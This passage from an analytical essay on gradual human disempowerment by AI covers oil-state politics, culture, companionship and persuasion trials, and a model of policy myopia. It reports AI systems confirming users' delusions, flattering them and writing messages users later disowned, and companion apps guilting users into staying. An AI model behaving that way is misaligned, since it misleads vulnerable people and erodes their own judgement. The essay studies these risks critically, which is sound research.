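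States that relied more on oil exports were substantially less democratic. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in the mid-1990s would score about 1.5 points lower on democracy because of its oil. The effect was smaller but remained when Ross allowed for regional differences in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the argument about dependence well, because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to private hands, whereas a mine or an oil field can fund a government with few workers.

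Ross suggests several ways oil could hinder democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say, and it can buy support with jobs and favours. It can also pay for a larger security force. And growth from oil may not bring the social changes that tend to produce democracy, such as wider education and more specialised work.

The study's main weakness is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross ran a "fixed effects" analysis, which is reported in a footnote. Angola differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and control variables cannot capture them all. A fixed effects analysis compares each country only with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as its colonial history.

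Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo designed their 2011 challenge to the resource curse around this problem. They applied fixed effects to data from 1800 to 2006 and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to obstruct democracy. They also followed 53 resource-reliant countries individually and concluded that 45 had either benefited or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Most of those two centuries contain little information about oil, because no country produced even $100 worth per person before 1918 and only four did in 1949. A handful of foreign companies also kept most of the profits from the developing world's oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and took the profits. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without substantial oil became democratic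 at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic more than twice as often, and the effect remained in the fixed-effects analysis.

Andersen and Ross also faulted the study of 53 countries for having no comparison group. The oil producers became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

Some suspicion is reasonable, since Ross was defending his own earlier finding and researchers can often produce a result by choosing where to split the data. But the nationalisations give an independent reason for the split, and the result holds for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990. Lall later reached the same conclusion after using statistical methods to fill in missing data. The finding of no curse appears to hold for most of history, but not for the period when governments controlled the money.

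More evidence comes from countries where the oil has started to run out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 oil producers before and after their year of peak production. Their democracy scores showed no unusual trend in the decade before the peak but began to rise straight afterwards. After 15 years, the scores were about 9 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the general trend among these countries. Government revenue fell after the peak, while pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. This is what one would expect if rulers had been using oil money to avoid answering to their citizens. The oil curse can therefore lift when the money stops, though income from AI might never run out.

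In the 1970s, oil became a political problem once the state itself received the income, but it is unclear whether states would receive the income from AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects governments to lose income tax just as more people need support, so that they have to "strike a deal" with AI companies, which would then gain power over what the state pays for. Outside the United States, governments might struggle even to tax these companies, which could shift their profits to tax havens. A country that could not tax them would have neither wages to tax nor AI income to spend. Its citizens would have more to fear from a bankrupt government than from a rich and indifferent one, and the history of oil states is little guide to the risk of bankruptcy.

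### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Most of this research is about whether oil helps dictatorships survive, but the worry about AI mainly concerns countries that are already democratic, where the record is much more reassuring. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not had an oil shock. In most cases oil harmed democracy in the long run, but not where democracy had been strong beforehand. Ross's model points the same way, although in his model the difference comes from wealth. A new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

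Norway is the standard example. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a competent civil service, little corruption and an active press. It put the proceeds into a public fund that Drago and Laine valued at over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 per person. The countries likely to adopt AI fastest have institutions more like Norway's than Angola's. If the outcome depends on the quality of institutions when the money arrives, many of these countries should be able to share it.

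But the Norwegian state still needs its citizens. Oil provides about 30% of its revenue, and most of the rest has to come from an economy in which people work. People also run the ministries and serve in the police and the army. Norway therefore shows that a strong democracy can withstand a large income that does not come from its people, but not what would happen if the state needed almost nothing from them.

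The dictatorships of Oman and Equatorial Guinea give a hint of how rulers behave without pressure from elections. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same ruler from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine use, attribute the generosity of states like Oman to credible threats of revolt. If Oman's ruler built clinics because he feared an uprising, an AI-rich ruler with automated surveillance and armed drones would have less reason to do so.

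### Votes without economic leverage

An obvious objection is that people can vote without being economically useful. Pensioners cannot strike and seldom serve in the army, yet political parties compete hard for their support. Courts hear cases from people who have never held a job. A majority living without wages would have an unusually strong reason to vote for redistribution, and nothing in an ordinary constitution would stop them.

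Others respond that people often won these rights, and have since defended them, by withholding something the state needed. Ross cites historians who trace the demand for representation in early modern England and France to rulers' attempts to raise taxes. Carvalho argues that industrial countries built their welfare states to head off socialist revolution. Drago and Laine borrow a much older example, the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and as massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread and inequality fell.

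This history is suggestive, but it leaves out counterexamples. Ross also quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in that region provoked revolts but hardly ever demands for democracy. The reason people gained a right may also differ from the reason they keep it. A country could have given conscripts the vote because it needed an army, and kept it for their grandchildren because everyone had come to see it as normal.

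Pensioners can keep their influence without any leverage of their own, but they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and who could bring the country to a halt to defend the pension system. So their example doesn't show that a whole population could keep its influence without leverage.

Suppose a president loses an election and refuses to leave. The supreme court rules against him, but it has no troops. Its ruling takes effect because civil servants stop processing his orders, police officers refuse to arrest his opponents, and perhaps railway workers go on strike. If AI systems did all these jobs and obeyed the president, there might be nobody left who could make him comply with the constitution, even though its text had not changed.

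The reply about votes is therefore right that rights need not depend on paying taxes or having a job, but they seem to depend on people who can refuse to carry out orders. A country could stop taxing wages and remain a democracy if people still held the decisive positions in its army, police and administration. A country with automated security forces might be in more danger even if it still relied on income tax, so the tax figures are an incomplete measure of the risk.

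Citizens could also lose influence without anyone breaking the law. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, until the rules become too complicated for people to follow without AI help. Crime might fall and public services improve in the meantime. Voters could still remove a minister whose policies they disliked, but the next minister would get the same advice from the same systems.

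## How could AI take over human attention and judgement?

Voters and customers need their own view of what they want before they can press for it. They form that view from friends, news, books, songs and arguments, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could come to supply most of these. The researchers use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. If AI shaped culture, governments and markets could keep responding to people's wishes while people had less and less influence over how those wishes formed.

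### Ideas and their human hosts

The argument draws on the study of cultural evolution, which examines how ideas and habits spread when people copy them and die out when nobody does. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, such as a recipe or a good way of settling disputes. Others spread because they exploit a weakness such as fear, or because their followers punish anyone who leaves. Until now, both kinds have needed people to remember them and pass them on, which limited how harmful they could become. A sect that told its members to stop eating would soon die out, and an idea that weakened a community would tend to decline with it.

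An idea could not keep spreading after it had ruined everyone who held it. A book might preserve it, but it could not spread again until someone read the book. This limit was always loose, since ideologies have driven people to murder and genocide, and a harmful custom can last for centuries if it offers its followers something in return.

The printing press and the video camera changed how ideas spread, but people still created the content and chose what to share. AI can write a story, pass it on and decide which stories to promote. If AI did most of this work, an idea could spread because AI systems process and transmit it easily, even if it harmed the people who held it. Eventually, ideas might spread without any human involvement.

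Kulveit and colleagues offer one early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. This kind of loop could also narrow the range of ideas in circulation. A few lines of prompting can now produce Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies. However, this is weak support for the full mechanism, because Sydney spread through people's fascination with it, and AI companies now adjust their products to keep it from appearing. The episode shows that models can learn and reproduce a pattern, but not that a pattern can spread without human interest.

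As long as AI produces songs and arguments for people, and companies make money only from human attention, human taste still determines which ones succeed. That would change if AI systems became a large part of the audience, or if AI became so good at holding people's attention and forming their judgements that their choices were no longer an independent check.

Even if AI produced culture entirely for people, they could have little influence over its direction. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

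### Why people might hand over their attention

Few people can get unlimited patience and affection from others. Friends get tired, and good therapists have waiting lists. An AI companion is always available and costs little, so people may turn to it even if each conversation is worse than one with a friend. Mentors and tutors are similarly scarce.

AI can also tailor what it produces to each person. A newspaper columnist has to choose one argument for thousands of readers, whereas a chatbot can try a different one on each. Websites already test several versions of a page and keep the one that holds visitors longest. AI could run similar tests on stories, jokes and political arguments, and so find psychological weak points much faster than people can.

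Once enough people use AI in this way, the others come under pressure to do the same. Suppose all but one of a committee's members have an AI system write their papers and summarise everybody else's. The papers get longer, and the member who reads them unaided can't keep up. Kulveit and colleagues expect that some parts of culture might end up like the legal system, which most people can use only with a lawyer's help.

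People learn to resist new kinds of manipulation, but slowly. They took years to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. Kulveit and colleagues call this learned caution "cultural antibodies", and worry that AI could produce new hazards faster than societies learn to recognise the old ones. This speed is dangerous even if human taste still determines what spreads, because an idea can be very appealing for the few months before its effects become clear.

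In surveys cited by *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI daily. Emotional use is less common. In a representative sample of 2,028 British adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Most of these users turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companionship apps. These figures show how many people use AI and how often, but not for how long.

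### Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, for signs that people were ceding their judgement to AI. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. The other two worked at Anthropic.

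They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, value judgements are not authentically their own, or actions do not match their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when that isn't her own view. Or she might ask it to draft her public comment and then send a draft that doesn't express her position.

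By this definition, people can lose a skill or defer to others without being disempowered. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with satellite navigation, and a patient can sensibly follow a doctor's advice.

A transcript seldom shows what a user really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these distortions. A smaller AI model first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. The researchers worked from ratings and summaries to avoid reading users' messages. Anthropic gives the following approximate rates in its account of the results.

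| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

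Severe cases are rare, but AI companies handle a very large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' beliefs, if its rate were the same as Claude's.

The rates were much higher when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and 5% of those on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The potential for distortion was also higher when users were distressed, emotionally attached to the AI, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute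 crisis.

In the severe cases, Claude more often agreed with a falsehood the user already believed, and seldom invented one. It answered suspicions of surveillance or claims to be a prophet with words like "CONFIRMED". In other conversations it called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote romantic messages with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for this help and accepted it with little resistance. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily ceding their judgement and Claude obliging them. This fits the gradual disempowerment hypothesis better than the idea that AI takes over people's judgement by manipulating them.

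The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In about 1 in 5,600, users had taken an action that didn't match their values, typically by sending a message that Claude had written. Some later wrote, "It wasn't me." The researchers found no clear case of distorted value judgements, but people may not notice such a change in themselves, and those who do may not return to tell the chatbot.

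### Rising rates and high ratings

Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Personal topics also became more common, but this doesn't explain the whole rise, because the rate went up within those topics as well.

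Anthropic had released new models shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase continued gradually over several months instead of jumping at the release. Users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or the sample may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people press thumbs down over a wrong answer, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations. The rise is therefore real in that sample but may not reflect Claude's users as a whole.

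Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs up than average. Their ratings were below average when they showed regret over an action, but above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief. This is a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on user feedback, because people who don't realize they have been misled have no reason to complain.

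AI companies use human ratings in training, so if users reward flattery, training could favour models that flatter, which would be a form of cultural selection. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Selecting those answers did not much change the rate of disempowering answers, so this preference model neither pushed Claude towards disempowering people nor protected them from it.

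The exact rates are uncertain. Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is an easy test on a four-level scale, since a program that rated everything "mild" would miss by more than one level only on severe cases. When severe cases make up less than a thousandth of the total, misreading even a few harmless conversations as severe could inflate the rate substantially. The initial filter also discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the measured rates too low. Sharma and colleagues also advise against treating their figures as precise.

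A larger problem is that the study only looks at single conversations. Someone who asks Claude for a little reassurance every evening for a year might never have a conversation that rates above "mild", yet end up unable to make a decision alone. Another person might have one alarming conversation, talk to her sister the next day and forget about it. The transcripts also don't show what users would have done without AI. A lonely man with a conspiracy theory might have found a forum that encouraged him more than Claude did.

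Individual distortions also don't translate directly into a loss of collective influence. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without such distortions. A population of clear-headed people with authentic values could still lose control of an economy that didn't need their work. The study is better evidence about the quality of people's judgement than about how much influence that judgement has.

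### Companions that people want more and like less

Unlike transcripts, controlled trials can show whether AI causes a change in people. In the most informative trial on companionship, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same AI model and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions' behavior ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers created them by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, which let them vary this behavior somewhat like a dose.

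In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people became more attached over the month. Their sadness when conversations ended increased, and it increased faster with the warmer versions. These versions also raised people's interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points. A moderately warm model had the strongest effects, while the warmest one put people off. Typical models released in 2025 were a little less warm than that moderately warm model, and models had been getting warmer since 2023.

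This attachment did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health. At the end of the month, those who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, mainly because the politics group had improved.

Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, in that they came to want the AI more while liking it less. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking had each gone up or down, and chance alone could put about a quarter of them in that group. The comparison between versions of the AI is more meaningful. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, there was one more for every 11 people.

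*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports another four-week trial, with 981 participants. People who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

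Some evidence suggests that AI advice changes how people feel about asking each other for help. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Afterwards, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking other people. But every group talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how much of that drop was due to the AI rather than, for example, spending days thinking about difficult relationships.

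AI companions may be less addictive than their reputation suggests. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The review also describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making them feel guilty, which kept them engaged for longer. Designers could easily remove this tactic, so at least part of the danger comes from business decisions rather than from AI companionship being irresistible.

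### Changing minds and prompting action

AI can also influence people who feel no attachment to it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI model tried to persuade some of them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

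The conversations lasted seven minutes on average and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects match or exceed those of many face-to-face canvassing campaigns. The second experiment compared eight strategies. The least effective, which relied on facts about the issue, raised the share by 16.2 points, and a combination of all the methods raised it by 23.7.

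The facts strategy was, however, among the best at changing people's opinions. Across models and strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between success at changing opinions and success at getting signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did, so much of what looks like persuasion was mobilisation. A woman who opposes nuclear weapons and signs a petition because a chatbot encouraged her has not obviously lost her judgement, but whoever instructed the chatbot has gained some influence over when she acts on that judgement.

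Conversations with an AI can change people's opinions, and part of the change can last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model, depending on the model. In a follow-up one month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' original effect remained.

There is weaker evidence that AI gains much power by tailoring its words to the individual. Akbulut and colleagues personalised a model with either memories of earlier conversations or answers to a long questionnaire. Neither method made people feel closer to the AI or accept more of its impossible suggestions than an unpersonalised model did. They also cite an earlier persuasion study in which personalising arguments had only a small effect, though another study found that messages matched to people's personalities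 worked better. So far, repeated conversation seems to matter more than a detailed profile.

Participants in these experiments had a reason to keep listening because the researchers paid them. A campaign would first have to persuade people to spend seven minutes talking to its chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to talk to the chatbot, rather than choosing the arguments, is the main obstacle to large-scale AI persuasion.

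### A flood of music that few people hear

Music streaming shows how hard it can be for AI content to win attention. According to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026. On peak days these made up more than half of all new music. But AI-generated tracks drew only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone had manipulated the counts, usually to collect royalties. At that rate of fraud, genuine listening to AI music would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

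The supply of AI-generated music has grown quickly without a matching rise in listening. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reported in April that daily uploads had risen from 10,000 to about 75,000 in little more than a year. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) put their share of streams at 1% to 3% at that time. If producing more were enough to take over a culture, AI music should have gained a visible share of listening by now.

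Listeners are only partly responsible for this result, because Deezer detects AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. The Star reported that AI-generated bands were drawing millions of streams on Spotify, where listeners may not know how a song was made. Deezer (2026) found that 43% of the people who switched to its service already had AI tracks in their playlists. It also found that 97% of listeners in a blind test could not tell AI music from human music, which makes AI music hard to avoid by ear.

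The figures therefore show that a large supply of AI content need not capture attention if someone controls what gets recommended. In a survey of eight countries that Deezer commissioned, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, and the company plans to add that option before the end of 2026. Listeners can act on this preference only because Deezer chose to identify the tracks. On a service that earned more by promoting cheap AI music, the same listeners might hear a good deal of it without choosing to.

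## Would the loss reinforce itself, or would people notice and reverse it?

Deezer's decision to label AI music depends on what the company earns and what the law requires, so people's influence over culture depends partly on their influence over the economy and the state. People who lose influence in one of these systems could use another to recover it, for example by voting for a labelling law, but a company that gains influence in one could also use it to gain more in the others.

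### From savings to lobbying and back

A freight company that replaces its drivers and dispatchers with AI could spend a little of what it saves on a trade association that lobbies for a law allowing lorries to run with nobody on board. It could also pay for advertisements about road safety, and a television channel that depends on the advertising might give the drivers' complaints less airtime. If legislators pass the law, automation becomes cheaper for every freight company, including those that had held back. When the next bill comes up, the industry has more to spend on lobbying, and the drivers' union has fewer members and a smaller budget to oppose it.

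Each step has precedents. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. They add that companies investing heavily in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites. Influence also runs in other directions. Governments decide which contracts the courts will enforce, and a public that despises an industry can make it hard for that industry to hire, but none of these connections inherently favours human interests.

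Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes the same loop starting from culture. People form their values through culture, so a distorted culture distorts politics. Distorted politics then produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts culture further. This is plausible, but the paper cites only one source, from 2014, for its claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections.

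A feedback loop can reinforce itself without growing indefinitely. Suppose that every $100 of extra profit from automation leads, through lobbying, to rules that bring in another $50, which lead to another $25, with each round bringing in half as much as the last. The total approaches $200. If each round instead brought in 10% more than the last, profits would keep growing until something else limited them. Kulveit and colleagues show that the connections exist, but not how strong they are.

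The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested whether money could shape policy. AI-focused super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, whose biggest donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, co-author of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the primary, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

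After that, the industry became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, which observers attributed to public hostility towards AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the AI groups and the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs together and found that they had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. White reached the same conclusion in a follow-up, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

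So a rich industry could not easily use campaign money to elect a friendly Congress when the public was hostile. But most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races also lost, so a bad election for the party may explain part of the result, and companies can still lobby whoever won. The split between the two networks may matter more in the long run, because AI money funded both sides of the argument about regulation, whereas every company in the freight example wants the same law.

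### Shell games and flinches

Kulveit has complained that discussions of disempowerment tend to become a "shell game", in which people answer a concern about the economy, the state or culture by pointing to one of the other two. When he explains how automation could reduce people's economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute the money. When he explains why the state might stop serving its citizens, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will prevent that. If he then raises the danger to culture, they propose an economic or regulatory remedy. He finds the pattern especially common among specialists in one of the three systems.

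Each reply is reasonable by itself, but AI could weaken implicit alignment in all three systems at about the same time. Relying on one system to repair another also puts more strain on the system doing the repair. A state that pays most people's income gains leverage over them just as they lose leverage over the state. A government that protects citizens from manipulative AI content has to decide what counts as manipulative, which gives it power over what voters hear. More direct democracy would reduce officials' power, but it would also make policy more sensitive to manipulated opinion.

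Kulveit also describes a "flinch", in which people follow the argument for a while and then turn to a side question, such as whether machines could really replace masseurs, or to a more familiar danger from AI. He suspects that careers and research funding built around other risks encourage this. He may be right, but explaining why people ignore an argument doesn't make the argument correct, and some of his readers replied that they simply found the scenario unlikely. The complaint about shell games is more useful because it means that anyone who relies on the state to protect people should be able to explain what would keep the state responsive after people had lost their economic leverage.

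Tom Davidson, who has studied how small groups could use AI to seize power, asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why the three systems, if they serve people fairly well today, wouldn't help one another stay that way. People with money, for example, can pay for media they value and support politicians who protect their wealth. One of the original paper's authors answered that close connections between the systems could just as easily make them all serve people worse. That seems correct, but neither this answer nor the shell-game complaint shows which outcome is more likely.

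### Sahoo's model of policy myopia

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a version of the loop in equations. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises while neglecting slower and larger dangers. In the scenario, governments have let AGI systems allocate their resources, and systems that compete for attention push officials towards whatever is causing outrage that week. Analysts who work on long-term risks move to emergency duty or leave, until the institution can no longer challenge the AI's recommendations. Meanwhile, the AI keeps pursuing the values people first gave it. Sahoo imagines a system built in 2026 that gives too little weight to the far future or to digital minds, and that nobody can correct by 2050.

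The main equation describes human capacity C, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change the AI's recommendations, from one year to the next:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U is 1 in a year when people's capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. The parameters δ and α set how quickly delegation and disuse erode capacity. In a second equation, Dₜ = f(Sₜ, 1/Cₜ), delegation rises when AI amplifies outrage more strongly (S) and when capacity (C) falls. A loss of capacity therefore increases delegation, which reduces capacity further.

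In the baseline, Sahoo sets δ at 8% and α at 9%. If the AI makes every decision and people's capacity goes unused, that capacity falls by 17% a year, from 100 to 83, then to 69, and to about 6 after fifteen years. Sahoo also tries slower and faster rates.

| Case | δ | α | Largest yearly loss | Years until the loss is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% | 2% | 5% | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 8% | 9% | 17% | 15–20 |
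| Fast | 15% | 15% | 30% | 8–12 |

Sahoo concludes that the endpoint stays the same and only the date varies. However, the form of the equation guarantees this result, because everything inside the brackets is subtracted from 1. Capacity can never rise, and it stays level only if people delegate nothing and keep their skills in use. If training restored 10 points of capacity every year, capacity in the baseline case would settle at about 59 instead of falling to zero. Sahoo argues that institutions would not pay for such training because crises would always seem more urgent. This may be true, but it is an assumption about budgets, not a result of the model.

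The point of no return is also an addition to the equations, neither of which contains a threshold or a variable for values. Sahoo nevertheless reports that fixed values would produce a 68% "welfare divergence" by 2050. In the simulations, safeguards such as registers for contesting AI decisions delay irreversibility from about 18 years to 25. A complete redesign of institutions lets capacity recover, although the published equation has no term that would allow this.

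The parameters come from research on other subjects, such as outsourcing, the privatisation of British prisons and the Pentagon's use of contractors. The rate of skill loss is based partly on a 2009 paper, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is an odd source for how quickly professionals lose expertise.

Sahoo's only historical test uses the American federal budget. Spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and did not recover after the financial crisis. Sahoo calls this a drop from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, but the government spends trillions, so the percentages make sense only as shares of the two categories Sahoo compares, prevention and emergencies. If the classification is sound, the figures support the narrower claim that emergencies can crowd out prevention for many years. They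 don't show what happens when people delegate decisions to AI, because AI played little part in those budgets.

The measurements Sahoo proposes could be more valuable than the simulations. They include how often officials challenge an AI's recommendations and how long prevention experts stay in their jobs. A drop in challenges alone would be ambiguous, since the recommendations might have improved, but a drop combined with a loss of experts would be worrying.

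### What could push back

Sahoo's equation includes nothing that counteracts the loss. Jedlička argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues have the same gap, because all their feedback reinforces the trend. Nothing in them works like a thermostat, which turns the heating off when a room gets warm. This criticism is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, though mainly to explain how surveillance and automated forces could contain them.

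Jedlička expects people to organise, as they have before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots two decades later. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Layoffs caused by a company's own bad decisions also create opponents of AI if the public blames AI for them.

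This could lead to open conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people AI has displaced. Jedlička does not predict who would win, and notes that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. The historical examples are not very reassuring, since the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and a writers' strike works only while studios need writers.

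Differences between countries are another obstacle to the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. AI will therefore spread at different speeds and have different effects. A country that kept its people in charge could serve as an example to others. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would give up some of AI's economic benefits, so people could have the least influence in the most powerful economies. A ruling party can also keep tight control without giving its citizens influence.

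Jedlička finds another source of resistance in psychology. According to reactance theory, people who feel that something threatens a freedom want to restore it, so an AI that monitors or directs people may provoke them to rebel. People can also become attached to AI, as some did in the trials of AI companions. Jedlička expects both reactions and thinks they could become rival political movements.

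The critique's most original idea is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička argues that merely expecting one could cause an upheaval large enough to change how AI develops. This resembles a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. With AI, the expectation could also defeat itself, if people who expected to lose control acted in time to prevent it.

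Unlike other routes to a stall, this one would stop AI progress because people used their influence rather than lost it. The stall would last only if the revolt succeeded in every country able to build advanced AI, which Jedlička's own point about national differences makes unlikely. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. The critique shows that a smooth decline is only one of several possibilities, but it gives no estimate of how likely people are to recover the influence they have lost.

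### Can the response wait?

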